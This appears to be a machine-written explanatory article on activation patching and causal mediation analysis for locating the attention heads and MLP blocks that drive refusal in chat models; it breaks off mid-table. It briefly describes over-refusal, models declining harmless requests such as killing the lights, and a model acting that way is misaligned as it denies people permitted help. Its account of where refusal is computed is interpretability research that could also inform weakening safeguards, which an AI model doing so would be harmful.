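# Activation patching and indirect effects for locating the model components that drive refusal

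## Refusal, activations and the patching operation

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. Researchers have used it to study how language models recall facts, choose pronouns and answer multiple-choice questions. They have also used it to study refusal, where a chat model declines a request.

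Chat models learn to refuse late in their training. A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the web, then trains it again on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the resulting model as one that follows instructions over a wide range of tasks and declines those that break its developer's safety policies, such as requests for help with violence. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that models still answer some plainly harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Researchers call the second error over-refusal. A question about how to kill the lights in a room could trigger it, for example, because the word "kill" also appears in requests that a model ought to decline.

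Counting refusals does not reveal where in the model they come from, because two refusals with identical wording can have different causes. A model may decline because a request breaks a safety policy or because it lacks the knowledge to answer, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats these as separate types that share some internal structure. Compliance is just as ambiguous, since Zhao and colleagues found that a model answered some harmful requests even though its internal states for them still clustered with those for the harmful requests it refused. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) criticises behavioural tests in general for scoring a model's predictions but typically not connecting them to its internal structure.

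### One request on its way through a transformer

Suppose a user types "Tell me how to make a bomb". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer of the model adds its output. In the notation that Meng, Bau and colleagues use in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), layer l updates the stream at position i like this:

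h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here h is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention heads add to it, and m is what the layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP, a small network) adds to it.

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one. It takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from the residual streams at those positions and adds a transformed version of the sum to the stream at its own position. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and the term a in the formula is the sum of their outputs (*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, 2026). The MLP block then applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. An activation is the vector that one of these parts produces at one token position during a run. A component is a part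 whose output a researcher can replace, such as a head or an MLP block.

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Researchers watch the first answer token closely because a refusal usually begins there, with an opening such as "Sorry". *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) cites earlier measurements in which a safety-trained model's probabilities differed from those of one without safety training mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. A researcher can therefore learn a good deal about refusal from a single run over the prompt, without generating an answer.

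### Why the tokens after the request matter

Software wraps the user's message in a template before passing it to a chat model. The chat-template tokens are the fixed tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains why their position matters. A token can draw information only from the tokens before it. The template's opening tokens come before the request, so their activations are the same whatever the user asks. The chat-template tokens come after the request, so attention heads at those positions can copy information from it. Because the text of these tokens never varies, any difference in their activations between two requests of the same length must come from the requests. The model computes the first token of its answer at the position of the last chat-template token.

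Leong and colleagues tested whether models rely on the information that can move to the chat-template tokens, using six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. On harmful requests, some attention heads shifted weight at the final position away from the request and towards the chat-template tokens. They then patched values from runs on harmless requests into runs on harmful ones, either at the request's positions or at the chat-template positions, and tracked an estimate of how likely the model was to comply. Patching the chat-template positions changed the estimate much more, and in most models the gap remained as the patch covered more heads. The estimate came from a classifier on the model's final layer. The classifier averaged 98.7 per cent accuracy, but its estimate is only a proxy for whether the model's answers comply.

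Zhao and colleagues examined activations at the last token of the request and at the last chat-template token. They took cases where three models had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, and checked which normal cases these resembled. At the last request token, the activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful. At the last chat-template token, they grouped by whether the model refused. This suggests that the models represent harmfulness first and form the refusal afterwards, over the template tokens, which fits with the finding that the same models refused less often when those tokens were missing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports strong safety signals at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, so the pattern is not limited to one model family.

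*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), however, used patching and found that refusal is most actively constructed at the token immediately after the harmful phrase, wherever that phrase falls. The follow-up experiments compared that position with the final token in two models of about three billion parameters. For "Tell me how to make a bomb", the two accounts hardly conflict, because the harmful word ends the request and the next token already belongs to the template. They would differ more clearly on a long request with its harmful phrase near the beginning.

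Something similar happens outside refusal. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied multiple-choice questions. They could read off the model's selected option from the line break after the last option, well before the answer position, but could read off the letter to print only close to where the model prints it. Punctuation and formatting tokens seem to be convenient places for a model to store a result until it is needed.

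### The patching operation

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the basic procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The prompts "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a pie" differ in one word, so much of what a model computes about them (that the text is English, that it asks for instructions) should be the same.

1. Run the model on the source prompt, here the one about the bomb, and store its activations. This is the source run.
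2. Run the model on the base prompt, the one about the pie, and record the output. This is the base run.
3. Repeat the base run, but at one chosen place, say the output of one attention head at one chat-template token, replace the activation with the one stored from the source run. Let the rest of the computation proceed as usual.
4. Compare the output of this patched run with the output of the base run.

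If the patched model now leans towards refusing, the replaced activation was enough to cause that shift, even though the prompt is still about a pie. Researchers usually repeat steps 3 and 4 across many layers, positions and components, which they call a sweep.

A head adds its output to the residual stream, so patching it shifts the stream at that position by the head's output on the bomb prompt minus its output on the pie prompt. Patching a head that has the same output on both prompts therefore does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with a pair of prompts asking which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between these prompts finds components that process the person but not those that only register that the answer is a country. Earlier layers and earlier positions stay as they were in the base run, while later computation at that position and the ones after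 it starts from the altered stream.

Patching one component leaves most of the pie run intact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a bypass around the patched component, carrying information from the base prompt to later layers, where it combines with the patched vector. Because the output depends on both, copying from pie to bomb can give a different result from copying in the other direction, and any formula for the indirect effect has to specify which prompt is the base. Replacing the entire residual stream at a position is less targeted than replacing one head, since it copies everything the source run had accumulated there up to that layer.

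Ablation, a related technique, replaces an activation with zero or an average. An activation may carry several kinds of information at once, so ablation may not show which one mattered. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating an activation could disrupt that answer because the activation encoded the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that the sentence concerns a location. With patching, the choice of the second prompt determines which of these the experiment tests. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language.

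### Information that is present and information that is used

Patching is an intervention: the researcher sets a value and observes what follows. A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property, such as whether the request is harmful. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists several ways a probe can mislead: it may detect a feature that only correlates with the property, the later layers may not use the information it detects, and a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed that a probe could recover information from a small network they had built so that this information never affected the output.

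Activations can also influence a model's output when probes recover little information from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions influenced the model's count, although probes could recover the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count accurately, but patching those positions had no influence on the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a probe for true and false statements and found that the features best aligned with its weights were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour. They needed an intervention to tell the two apart.

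*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses patching to test whether a group of attention heads that detects harmful content affects a second group that contributes to refusing. Disabling the first group weakened the second, but that could happen if both depended on something earlier in the model. The experimenters therefore swapped only the first group's output between paired harmful and neutral prompts, in six models, and left everything upstream unchanged. In five of the six, the second group's contribution followed the swap in both directions. The swap accounted for 19.5 to 34.6 per cent of the gap between harmful and neutral runs in one direction and 39.4 to 70.6 per cent in the other. A shared earlier cause cannot explain this, because nothing earlier changed. However, the experiment measured the second group's output, and a change there need not turn a refusal into an answer.

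### Origins of the method

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020. They gave the example of a drug that causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects their health, and compared a neuron or an attention head to the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 31.5 and 2.4 per cent. To measure how much of that change passed through one component, they kept "nurse" in the text and set the component to its value from the "man" prompt. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. If a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two at some location,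 then running it on 1, 2 and 3 with that location's activation taken from a run on 4, 5 and 6 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT models recall facts such as the city of the Space Needle. They worked from one prompt at a time, adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject and then restoring the original activations at one place after another. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single middle-layer state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points.

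Heimersheim and Nanda list causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention and causal tracing as other names for activation patching, and the three terms describe closely related operations. They advise against the term "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for any patching from an intact run into a corrupted one, while others use it only for the version with noise. Recent work on refusal uses pairs of prompts. For example, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) patched models layer by layer with 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

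## The indirect effect on compliance probability

In causal mediation analysis, the treatment is the cause and the mediator is an intermediate variable. In a patching experiment on refusal, the treatment is the switch from a harmless prompt to a harmful one, and the mediator is one component's activation. The outcome, Y, is the probability that the model complies, which experimenters estimate with a stated measure such as a classifier's verdict. The total effect is the change in Y when the prompt switches. The indirect effect is the part of that change that passes through the component, and the direct effect is the part that takes any other route. Despite its name, the direct effect includes routes through every other head and MLP block in the model.

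### Why the definition came late

To measure a direct effect, an experimenter can hold the mediator fixed, change the treatment and see whether the outcome changes. This method doesn't work for an indirect effect, because holding variables fixed never blocks the direct path. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) solves this problem by withholding the treatment but giving the mediator the value it would have had under treatment. One of his examples is sex discrimination in hiring. The direct effect of sex is the change in the number of men hired if employers treat men's applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change if men acquire the qualifications that women have but employers still treat them as men.

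Such quantities are hard to measure in people. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. In the drug and aspirin example, the indirect effect depends on what happens to an untreated patient who takes as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. The experimenter can learn that amount only by giving the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, recalls that researchers abandoned these effects for nine years after 1992, regarding them as having no empirical content.

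Language models do not have this obstacle. A model's weights stay the same between runs, so the value that the mediator "would have had" is the activation stored from the source run. The definitions from medicine therefore apply to patching without the untestable assumptions that medical researchers need to estimate the effects.

### Four runs and the effects between them

Let "bomb" stand for a harmful prompt and "pie" for its harmless partner. Write Y(prompt, source) for the compliance probability when the model reads the first-named prompt and the component's activation comes from the run on the second-named one. Y(pie, pie) and Y(bomb, bomb) are then the ordinary, unpatched runs. Y(pie, bomb) is the harmless prompt with the component's activation taken from the harmful run, and Y(bomb, pie) is the harmful prompt with the activation taken from the harmless run. The effects are differences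 between these four numbers:

TE = Y(bomb, bomb) − Y(pie, pie)

S = Y(pie, bomb) − Y(pie, pie)

N = Y(bomb, bomb) − Y(bomb, pie)

D = Y(bomb, pie) − Y(pie, pie)

TE is the total effect. S, the sufficiency effect, starts from a run in which the model would comply and measures how far the component's harmful-run activation alone moves Y. N, the necessity effect, starts from a run in which the model would refuse and measures how much of the refusal depends on that activation. D, the pure direct effect, is the change in Y when the prompt switches from harmless to harmful but the component keeps its harmless-prompt activation.

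Y is the probability of complying, so S or N is negative for a component that promotes refusal and positive for one that works against it. Both effects include the response of later heads and MLP blocks to the patch. Computing all these quantities for one component and one prompt pair takes four runs, two of which can be reused for every other component.

Ablation measures a different effect. Pearl distinguishes natural effects, where the mediator takes the value it would have had for each person, from controlled effects, where the experimenter sets it to one level for everybody. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect on this patient if aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is zero, but it has one if aspirin is held at some positive dose. Setting a head's output to zero on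 both prompts gives a controlled effect, so the result depends on the choice of zero. Ablation with an average has a related problem. As Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, no input produces the average activation, so such an experiment defines neither S nor its difference from N.

### The interaction between a component and the rest of the model

S and N measure the same component on the same pair of prompts, and they can still differ widely. Their difference is the interaction, I = N − S. Written out in terms of the four runs, it is

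I = Y(bomb, bomb) − Y(bomb, pie) − Y(pie, bomb) + Y(pie, pie)

Rearranging the definition gives N = S + I. To bring in the total effect, subtract Y(bomb, pie) from TE and add it back:

TE = [Y(bomb, bomb) − Y(bomb, pie)] + [Y(bomb, pie) − Y(pie, pie)] = N + D = S + I + D

*A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect into Direct, Indirect, and Interactive* (VanderWeele, 2013) introduced this three-part split for medical studies, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved it for transformers. Their proof uses the fact that all later computation depends only on the sum of the component's output and the bypass, which is everything else in the residual stream at that point. Each of these two parts can come from either prompt, which gives the four runs. S is the effect of changing the component's output while the bypass stays in its harmless state, and N is the effect of the same change while the bypass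 is in its harmful state. I is therefore how much the component's effect depends on the state of the bypass.

The interaction I depends on both the component and the bypass, so it can be counted with either. Grouping it with S gives N, and TE = N + D. Grouping it with D gives TE = S + (I + D), where I + D is the direct effect with the component held at its harmful-run value. A question such as "how much of the refusal goes through this head?" thus has two defensible answers, N and S, and an experimenter who reports only one has chosen whether to include I.

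Older mediation research mostly assumed linear models, where this choice does not arise. Pearl's 2014 article describes an educational programme t that raises the amount of homework m, which raises an exam score y. Without the random terms, the linear model is m = αt and y = βt + γm. When t goes from 0 to 1, the direct effect is β, the indirect effect is αγ, and they sum to the total. S and N both equal αγ. Now add a term κtm to the score, for a programme that also makes each hour of homework more useful. S is still αγ, because it measures the effect of the extra homework without the programme. N becomes αγ + ακ, and the interaction is ακ. Many operations in a transformer multiply their inputs or transform them nonlinearly, so we should expect terms like κtm.

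*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) illustrates the two extremes with a disease caused by irreversible damage and one caused by reversible damage. High exposure to radiation damages the gonads, and the damage causes infertility even if the exposure ends, so the effect runs through the damage alone and appears in S. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer if the reflux continues but heals without causing cancer if the reflux stops. In this simplified account, the inflammation matters only while the reflux is present, so S is zero and the whole effect appears in I. An experimenter who could give a healthy person the inflammation without the reflux would see no cancer and wrongly conclude that inflammation plays no part in the disease.

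### Two constructed cases

We can illustrate the same point for refusal with invented numbers. In both cases below, the model complies with the harmless prompt with probability 0.96 and with the harmful one with probability 0.04, so TE = 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.92. The cases differ only in the two patched runs.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Y(pie, bomb): harmless prompt, patched | 0.90 | 0.30 |
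| Y(bomb, pie): harmful prompt, patched | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| S | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| N | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| I | −0.44 | +0.64 |
| D | −0.42 | −0.90 |
| S as a share of TE | 7% | 72% |
| N as a share of TE | 54% | 2% |

The component in case A is needed for refusal but not enough to cause it. Patching its harmful-run activation into the harmless prompt lowers the compliance probability only from 0.96 to 0.90, while removing that activation on the harmful prompt raises it from 0.04 to 0.54. A later head that triggers refusal only when it receives two separate signals could produce these numbers, if the component supplies one of the signals. An experimenter who patched only from harmful to harmless would rule this component out.

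In case B the component is sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Copying its activation into the harmless run lowers compliance to 0.30, but removing it from the harmful run changes almost nothing, because another part of the model still produces the refusal. An experimenter who patched only from harmless to harmful would miss the component. S and D sum to −1.56, which overshoots the total effect of −0.92 because of double counting, and the positive interaction, I = +0.64, corrects for this.

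Heimersheim and Nanda explain the gap between the two patching directions by comparing such arrangements to AND and OR gates. Case A resembles an AND gate, which needs both inputs, and case B resembles an OR gate, which needs only one. The comparison is useful but limited. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that interactions with the same sign can come from quite different relationships between heads, so I alone does not show how the heads are related.

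The sign of the interaction I also depends on which outcome a paper measures. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure a score that rises when the model performs its task, so a positive interaction means that the rest of the model amplifies the component. When the outcome is compliance and the behaviour under study is refusal, amplification makes I negative, as in case A.

### The same effects under other names

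"Natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl holds the treatment at its baseline, so his natural indirect effect is S. VanderWeele follows Robins and Greenland in calling S the pure indirect effect, and uses "natural indirect effect" for N, where the treatment is switched on. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use VanderWeele's convention. In Pearl's terms, N is the natural indirect effect of switching from the harmful prompt to the harmless one, with the sign changed. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by adding "pure" or "total" to the name.

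| Here | Pearl | VanderWeele | *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect | pure natural indirect effect |
| N | minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse switch | natural indirect effect | total natural indirect effect |
| D | natural direct effect | pure direct effect | pure natural direct effect |

Interpretability researchers also use the terms "denoising" and "noising", calling one prompt clean and the other corrupted. Denoising means running the model on the corrupted prompt with a component set to its value from the clean prompt, and noising is the reverse. Neither has to involve noise. The terms suit factual recall, where the clean prompt is the one that leads to the right answer. With refusal, both prompts are ordinary text, and either can be called clean. If the harmful prompt is clean, denoising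 measures S. If the harmless prompt is clean, denoising copies harmless activations into the harmful run, which gives N with its sign reversed. A paper that reports "denoising effects" on refusal is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which prompt was the base.

Some papers also use "direct" and "indirect" differently. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) studied how multiple-choice answers change when the prompt assigns the model a persona such as "good student". They patched one component at a time and called the full result of the patch the component's total effect. To measure its direct effect, they swapped the component's output only at the end of the residual stream, just before the final normalisation, so that the change could not affect any later layer. They subtracted this from the total to get the indirect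 effect, which is the component's influence through later layers. They found that only the last MLP blocks had any direct effect on the answer, and that the early blocks affected it only through later blocks.

Poonia and Jain's total, direct and indirect effects all describe patching a single component. Because they patched in the denoising direction, their "total effect" corresponds to S, and their direct and indirect effects are two parts of S. In causal mediation analysis, by contrast, the total effect is the effect of switching the whole prompt, and the direct effect is the part that does not go through the component. An early head that passes all its information to later heads would have no direct effect under Poonia and Jain's definition, but it could have a large indirect effect under either definition.

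### Averages and percentages

Results for a single pair of prompts depend on the wording, so experimenters average each effect over many pairs. With n pairs, for example, the average sufficiency effect is (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)/n. Because the formulas involve only addition and subtraction, N = S + I and TE = S + I + D also hold for the averages.

Experimenters sometimes average in two stages. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for the attention heads that let a model infer a task, such as giving antonyms, from examples in the prompt. They inserted one head's mean activation over intact prompts into prompts with scrambled examples and recorded the change in the probability of the expected token. They averaged this change within each of 21 datasets and then across the datasets, which gives every dataset the same weight however many prompts it contains.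 A refusal study could likewise average within each kind of harmful request first, so that hundreds of prompts about weapons would not outweigh a handful about fraud. Because Opiełka and colleagues inserted a mean activation rather than the activation from one matched prompt, their measure is closely related to S but not identical to it.

An average effect near zero can mean that a component does nothing, or that its effects on different prompt pairs have opposite signs and cancel. The spread across pairs distinguishes the two cases. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs to examine 26 heads that earlier work had linked to a name-completion task in GPT-2 small. For 22 of the heads, the standard deviation of S across pairs was larger than the average. With 1,000 pairs the averages were still precise, but they were close to the effect on few individual prompts.

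Researchers divide by TE to compare models or sets of prompts with different total effects. The normalised effects S/TE and N/TE are the shares in the table of cases A and B. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) use a ratio of this kind to judge whole groups of connections. Their two runs use the same prompt, but in one they add a vector that shifts the model's tendency to refuse. They measure how much the output changes when the vector acts only through the connections under test, and divide this by the change when it acts through the whole model. They count a group as faithful if the ratio reaches 0.85.

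A component's average share of the total effect depends on whether the division comes before or after the averaging. For example, if one prompt pair has TE = −0.92 and S = −0.46, and another has TE = −0.02 and S = −0.03, the shares S/TE are 50 and 150 per cent, which average to 100 per cent. Averaging the effects first and then dividing gives −0.245/−0.47, or 52 per cent. The second pair raises the average of the shares from 50 to 100 per cent, even though the model's behaviour hardly differs between its two prompts. Dividing the average effect by the average total effect avoids this problem, as does leaving out pairs whose prompts the model treats alike. Even then, a share can exceed 100 per cent if a component's effect is larger than the total and other parts of the model act in the opposite direction. It can also be negative if the component's effect opposes the total effect.

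### Why the shares need not add up

Single-component effects do not divide up the total effect, so N/TE = 54 per cent in case A does not mean that other components account for the remaining 46. Suppose one head detects the harmful word and writes a signal to a chat-template token, a later head reads the signal and triggers the refusal, and no other component matters. Patching either head transfers the whole effect, so each has a share of 100 per cent and the shares sum to 200. Similarly, replacing the entire residual stream at every position after any one layer makes the first answer token come out exactly as in the source run. Each layer therefore has a share of 100 per cent, and in a model with 32 layers the shares would sum to 3,200 per cent.

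Heads that work in parallel distort the sum differently. If either of two heads can trigger the refusal alone, removing just one changes nothing, so their necessity effects add up to zero even though together they account for the whole effect. Their sufficiency effects add up to 200 per cent.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive the missing term. For two components A and B patched in the harmful run, the joint effect is

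N(A and B) = N(A) + N(B) + X(A, B)

where X is Y with only A patched, plus Y with only B patched, minus Y with both patched, minus Y with neither. In the chain of two heads, using the same unpatched probabilities as before, N(A) and N(B) are both −0.92 and X is +0.92. For the side-by-side heads, N(A) and N(B) are zero and X is −0.92. The joint effect is −0.92 both times.

With more than two components, the exact formula has a term for every group of two or more. Three components have four such groups, and ten have 1,013. A list of single-component effects includes none of these terms, so experimenters cannot use it to predict the effect of patching the top ten together and have to patch the whole group to measure it. Effects in real models do deviate from simple addition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of two early MLP blocks in GPT-2 small with averages, on a task about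 ranges of years. The score fell by 0.374 for one block, 0.517 for the other and 1.107 for both, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

### When the interaction is small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of I for a single component. Write δ_M for the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and δ_B for the difference between the two states of the bypass. Let Ψ be the function that takes the residual stream at the point where the component writes and returns Y. Then

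|I| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature of Ψ)

The double bars denote a vector's length. Curvature means the size of Ψ's second derivatives, which measure how quickly its slope changes. The maximum is over all states between the four runs.

For the proof, let s be the fraction of the way that the component has moved from its harmless to its harmful value, and let t be the same fraction for the bypass. Y is then a function g(s, t) on a square, with the four runs at its corners. S is the change in g along the edge where t = 0, and N is the change along the opposite edge, where t = 1. If the slope of g in the s direction is the same on both edges, S equals N. The mixed second derivative of g measures how fast this slope changes with t, and its average over the square is exactly I. Replacing the derivative with its largest possible value gives the bound.

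The interaction is therefore zero if either the component's output or the bypass is the same on both prompts, and small if both differ only a little between the prompts. It is also zero if the later computation is linear over the states in question, because the curvature is then zero, however far apart the activations are. This helps explain why Vig and colleagues found nearly equal effects in the two directions in their work on gender bias, where the prompts differed by a single pronoun. They then assumed in their framework that there was no interaction.

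That assumption is less justified for refusal. "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a pie" are close as text, but the bound depends on the distance between activations, which must be large somewhere in the model if it answers one prompt and refuses the other. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large distance does not prove a large interaction. The maximum curvature of a large model is also difficult to compute, whereas measuring the interaction I directly takes only the four runs.

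Measuring Y as a probability can also create an interaction, because probability is a nonlinear function of the logits. Suppose a model complies with the harmless prompt with probability 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) and with the harmful one with probability 0.20 (odds of 1 to 4). Suppose also that one component's harmful-run activation divides the odds of complying by eight, regardless of what the rest of the model is doing. Patching that activation into the harmless run lowers compliance from 0.99 to 0.925. Removing it from the harmful run raises the odds to 2 to 1, and compliance from 0.20 to 0.667. Then S = −0.065, N = −0.467 and I = −0.40, so the component looks much like the one in case A. In log-odds, however, its effect is the same in both runs and the interaction is zero.

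Cases A and B pass this check. In case A, the component's activation from the harmful run lowers the odds of complying by a factor of 2.7 on the harmless prompt and 28 on the harmful prompt. In case B, the factors are 56 and 1.5, respectively.

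## Choosing prompt pairs and a measure of refusal

Whether S and N describe refusal depends on the choice of prompt pair and of the measure Y, although their formulas are the same for any choice. A carelessly chosen pair introduces differences unrelated to refusal, and an insensitive measure can hide components that matter.

### What the two prompts should share

Any difference between two prompts can produce a patching effect, so the prompts should differ only in the property under study. Wording is hard to keep fixed, and models react to phrasing as well as to harm. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), changing only the wording removed 7.6 to 19.5 per cent of the refusals that five Qwen3.5 models gave to harmful requests.

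Phrasing can also make a model refuse a harmless request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that safety training teaches models to refuse in response to harmless phrases that resemble parts of the harmful training requests, including plain appeals for help. One trigger was a request to explain how to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". Refusals became rarer as the experimenters rephrased the triggers to look less like the training requests. So if the harmful prompts in a study mostly ask for steps and the harmless ones mostly ask for facts, patching may find components that respond to requests for steps.

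The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, in matching positions. "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a pie" line up in any tokenizer that keeps both nouns whole. "Tell me how to make an apple pie" has an extra token, which moves every chat-template token after it by one place. If the experimenter counts positions from the start, the patch then copies activations between the word "pie" and the first template token of the bomb prompt. Counting back from the end lines up the template tokens again, although the words of the request still don't match. In *How Alignment Routes*, a study of the components that turn detected content into a refusal, Frank (2026) patched each head at every position that the two prompts had in common, a procedure that is safest when the lengths are equal.

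The template also has to stay the same. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template tokens that follow harmful instructions, the refusal rate fell by 15 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. If the two prompts in a pair had different templates, the measured effect would therefore combine the effects of the template and the request.

Finally, the model has to behave differently on the two prompts, regardless of how the dataset labels them. Frank's political prompts cover 15 topics that are sensitive in China, with eight prompts each. By automated labels, Qwen3-8B refused only nine of the 120, and eight of those nine were about Tiananmen Square. On most of the others it gave factual, slanted or evasive answers. If the model refuses neither prompt in a pair, the total effect on refusal is close to zero, so patching has almost no effect to attribute to individual components.

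### How the pair sets the question

As with the prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, patching can find only what differs between the two runs. Changing "bomb" to "pie" makes the request harmless but also changes its topic from explosives to food. If a later head uses the topic, components that track the topic will show an effect along with those that track harm. The pair "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to spot a bomb" changes the act but keeps the topic, so patching no longer picks out a head that only registers the word "bomb".

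*Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds pairs of this kind for testing models' refusals. Both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but one is a request for a factual explanation and the other is a request for advocacy or persuasion. The paper also generates harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "shoot" in a competitive game or "liquidate assets" in venture capital. Pairing each of these with a prompt that uses the same word in a harmful sense would separate components that respond to the word from those that respond to its meaning.

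Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much patching results depend on which prompt tokens are changed. They used a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and the correct continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", most variants of patching found at most one of these heads. When they changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every variant found all three. They recommend trying several different token changes.

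Comparing two requests misses some components, whichever requests the experimenter chooses. A head that makes the model slightly more likely to refuse any request contributes to refusal, but its S and N are both zero. Finding it requires ablation or a prompt pair that varies something other than the request.

### Matched pairs and unmatched sets

Frank pairs "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?", which keeps the form of the question, the year and the political weight. For harmful requests, Frank took 88 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection, wrote 32 more by hand, and gave each a harmless partner with a parallel structure. Some mismatch always remains. The two 1989 events took place in different countries and ended differently, so the activations of components that process those facts also differ between the runs.

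The alternative is to pair harmful prompts with harmless ones at random. Such pairs are quick to assemble and cover many kinds of request, but each patch then also carries differences in topic, wording and often length. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of differences that vary from pair to pair, but it cannot remove consistent ones, such as harmful prompts being longer or blunter than the harmless ones.

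Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small, narrow changes between prompts while exploring, because these help show what each component tracks. They add that denoising tends to miss components and noising tends to flag too many, and that narrow changes make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions. A study of refusal could therefore search with prompt pairs that differ in one word, then check the result on a broad, loosely matched set.

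Word frequency in the prompts can change which components a search finds. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small Pythia models a copying task in which only the frequency of the tokens varied. They ran an automated method 75 times that patches connections between components and discards those with little effect. Rare and common tokens led to visibly different subnetworks, and those for rare tokens were larger. But in all except the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the subnetworks' performance, so the differences hardly affected the computation. Harmful requests may well use rarer words than the harmless requests they are paired with, so different prompt sets can produce different lists of "refusal components" even if the model refuses in only one way.

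The number of pairs also matters. When Frank increased the set from 16 pairs to 120, the leading candidate in a Llama model changed to a head in a much later layer. Frank used at least 120 pairs for the main results.

### What to put in place of the activation

Replacement values can come from a matched prompt, but researchers also use zeros, averages and activations from inputs with added noise. We can compare what each removes in a simplified case where a component outputs c on a harmless prompt and c + d on its harmful partner. Here c is what the component computes about what the prompts share, and d is what the change of prompt adds. We write c̄ for the average of c over many prompts and assume that d is the same for every pair. The table lists what happens to the component's output, c + d, in a run on the harmful prompt.

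| Replacement | New output | What the patch removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched harmless prompt | c | d | Needs aligned pairs and cannot find what they share |
| Unmatched harmless prompt, with shared part c′ | c′ | d + (c − c′) | Brings in another prompt's topic and wording |
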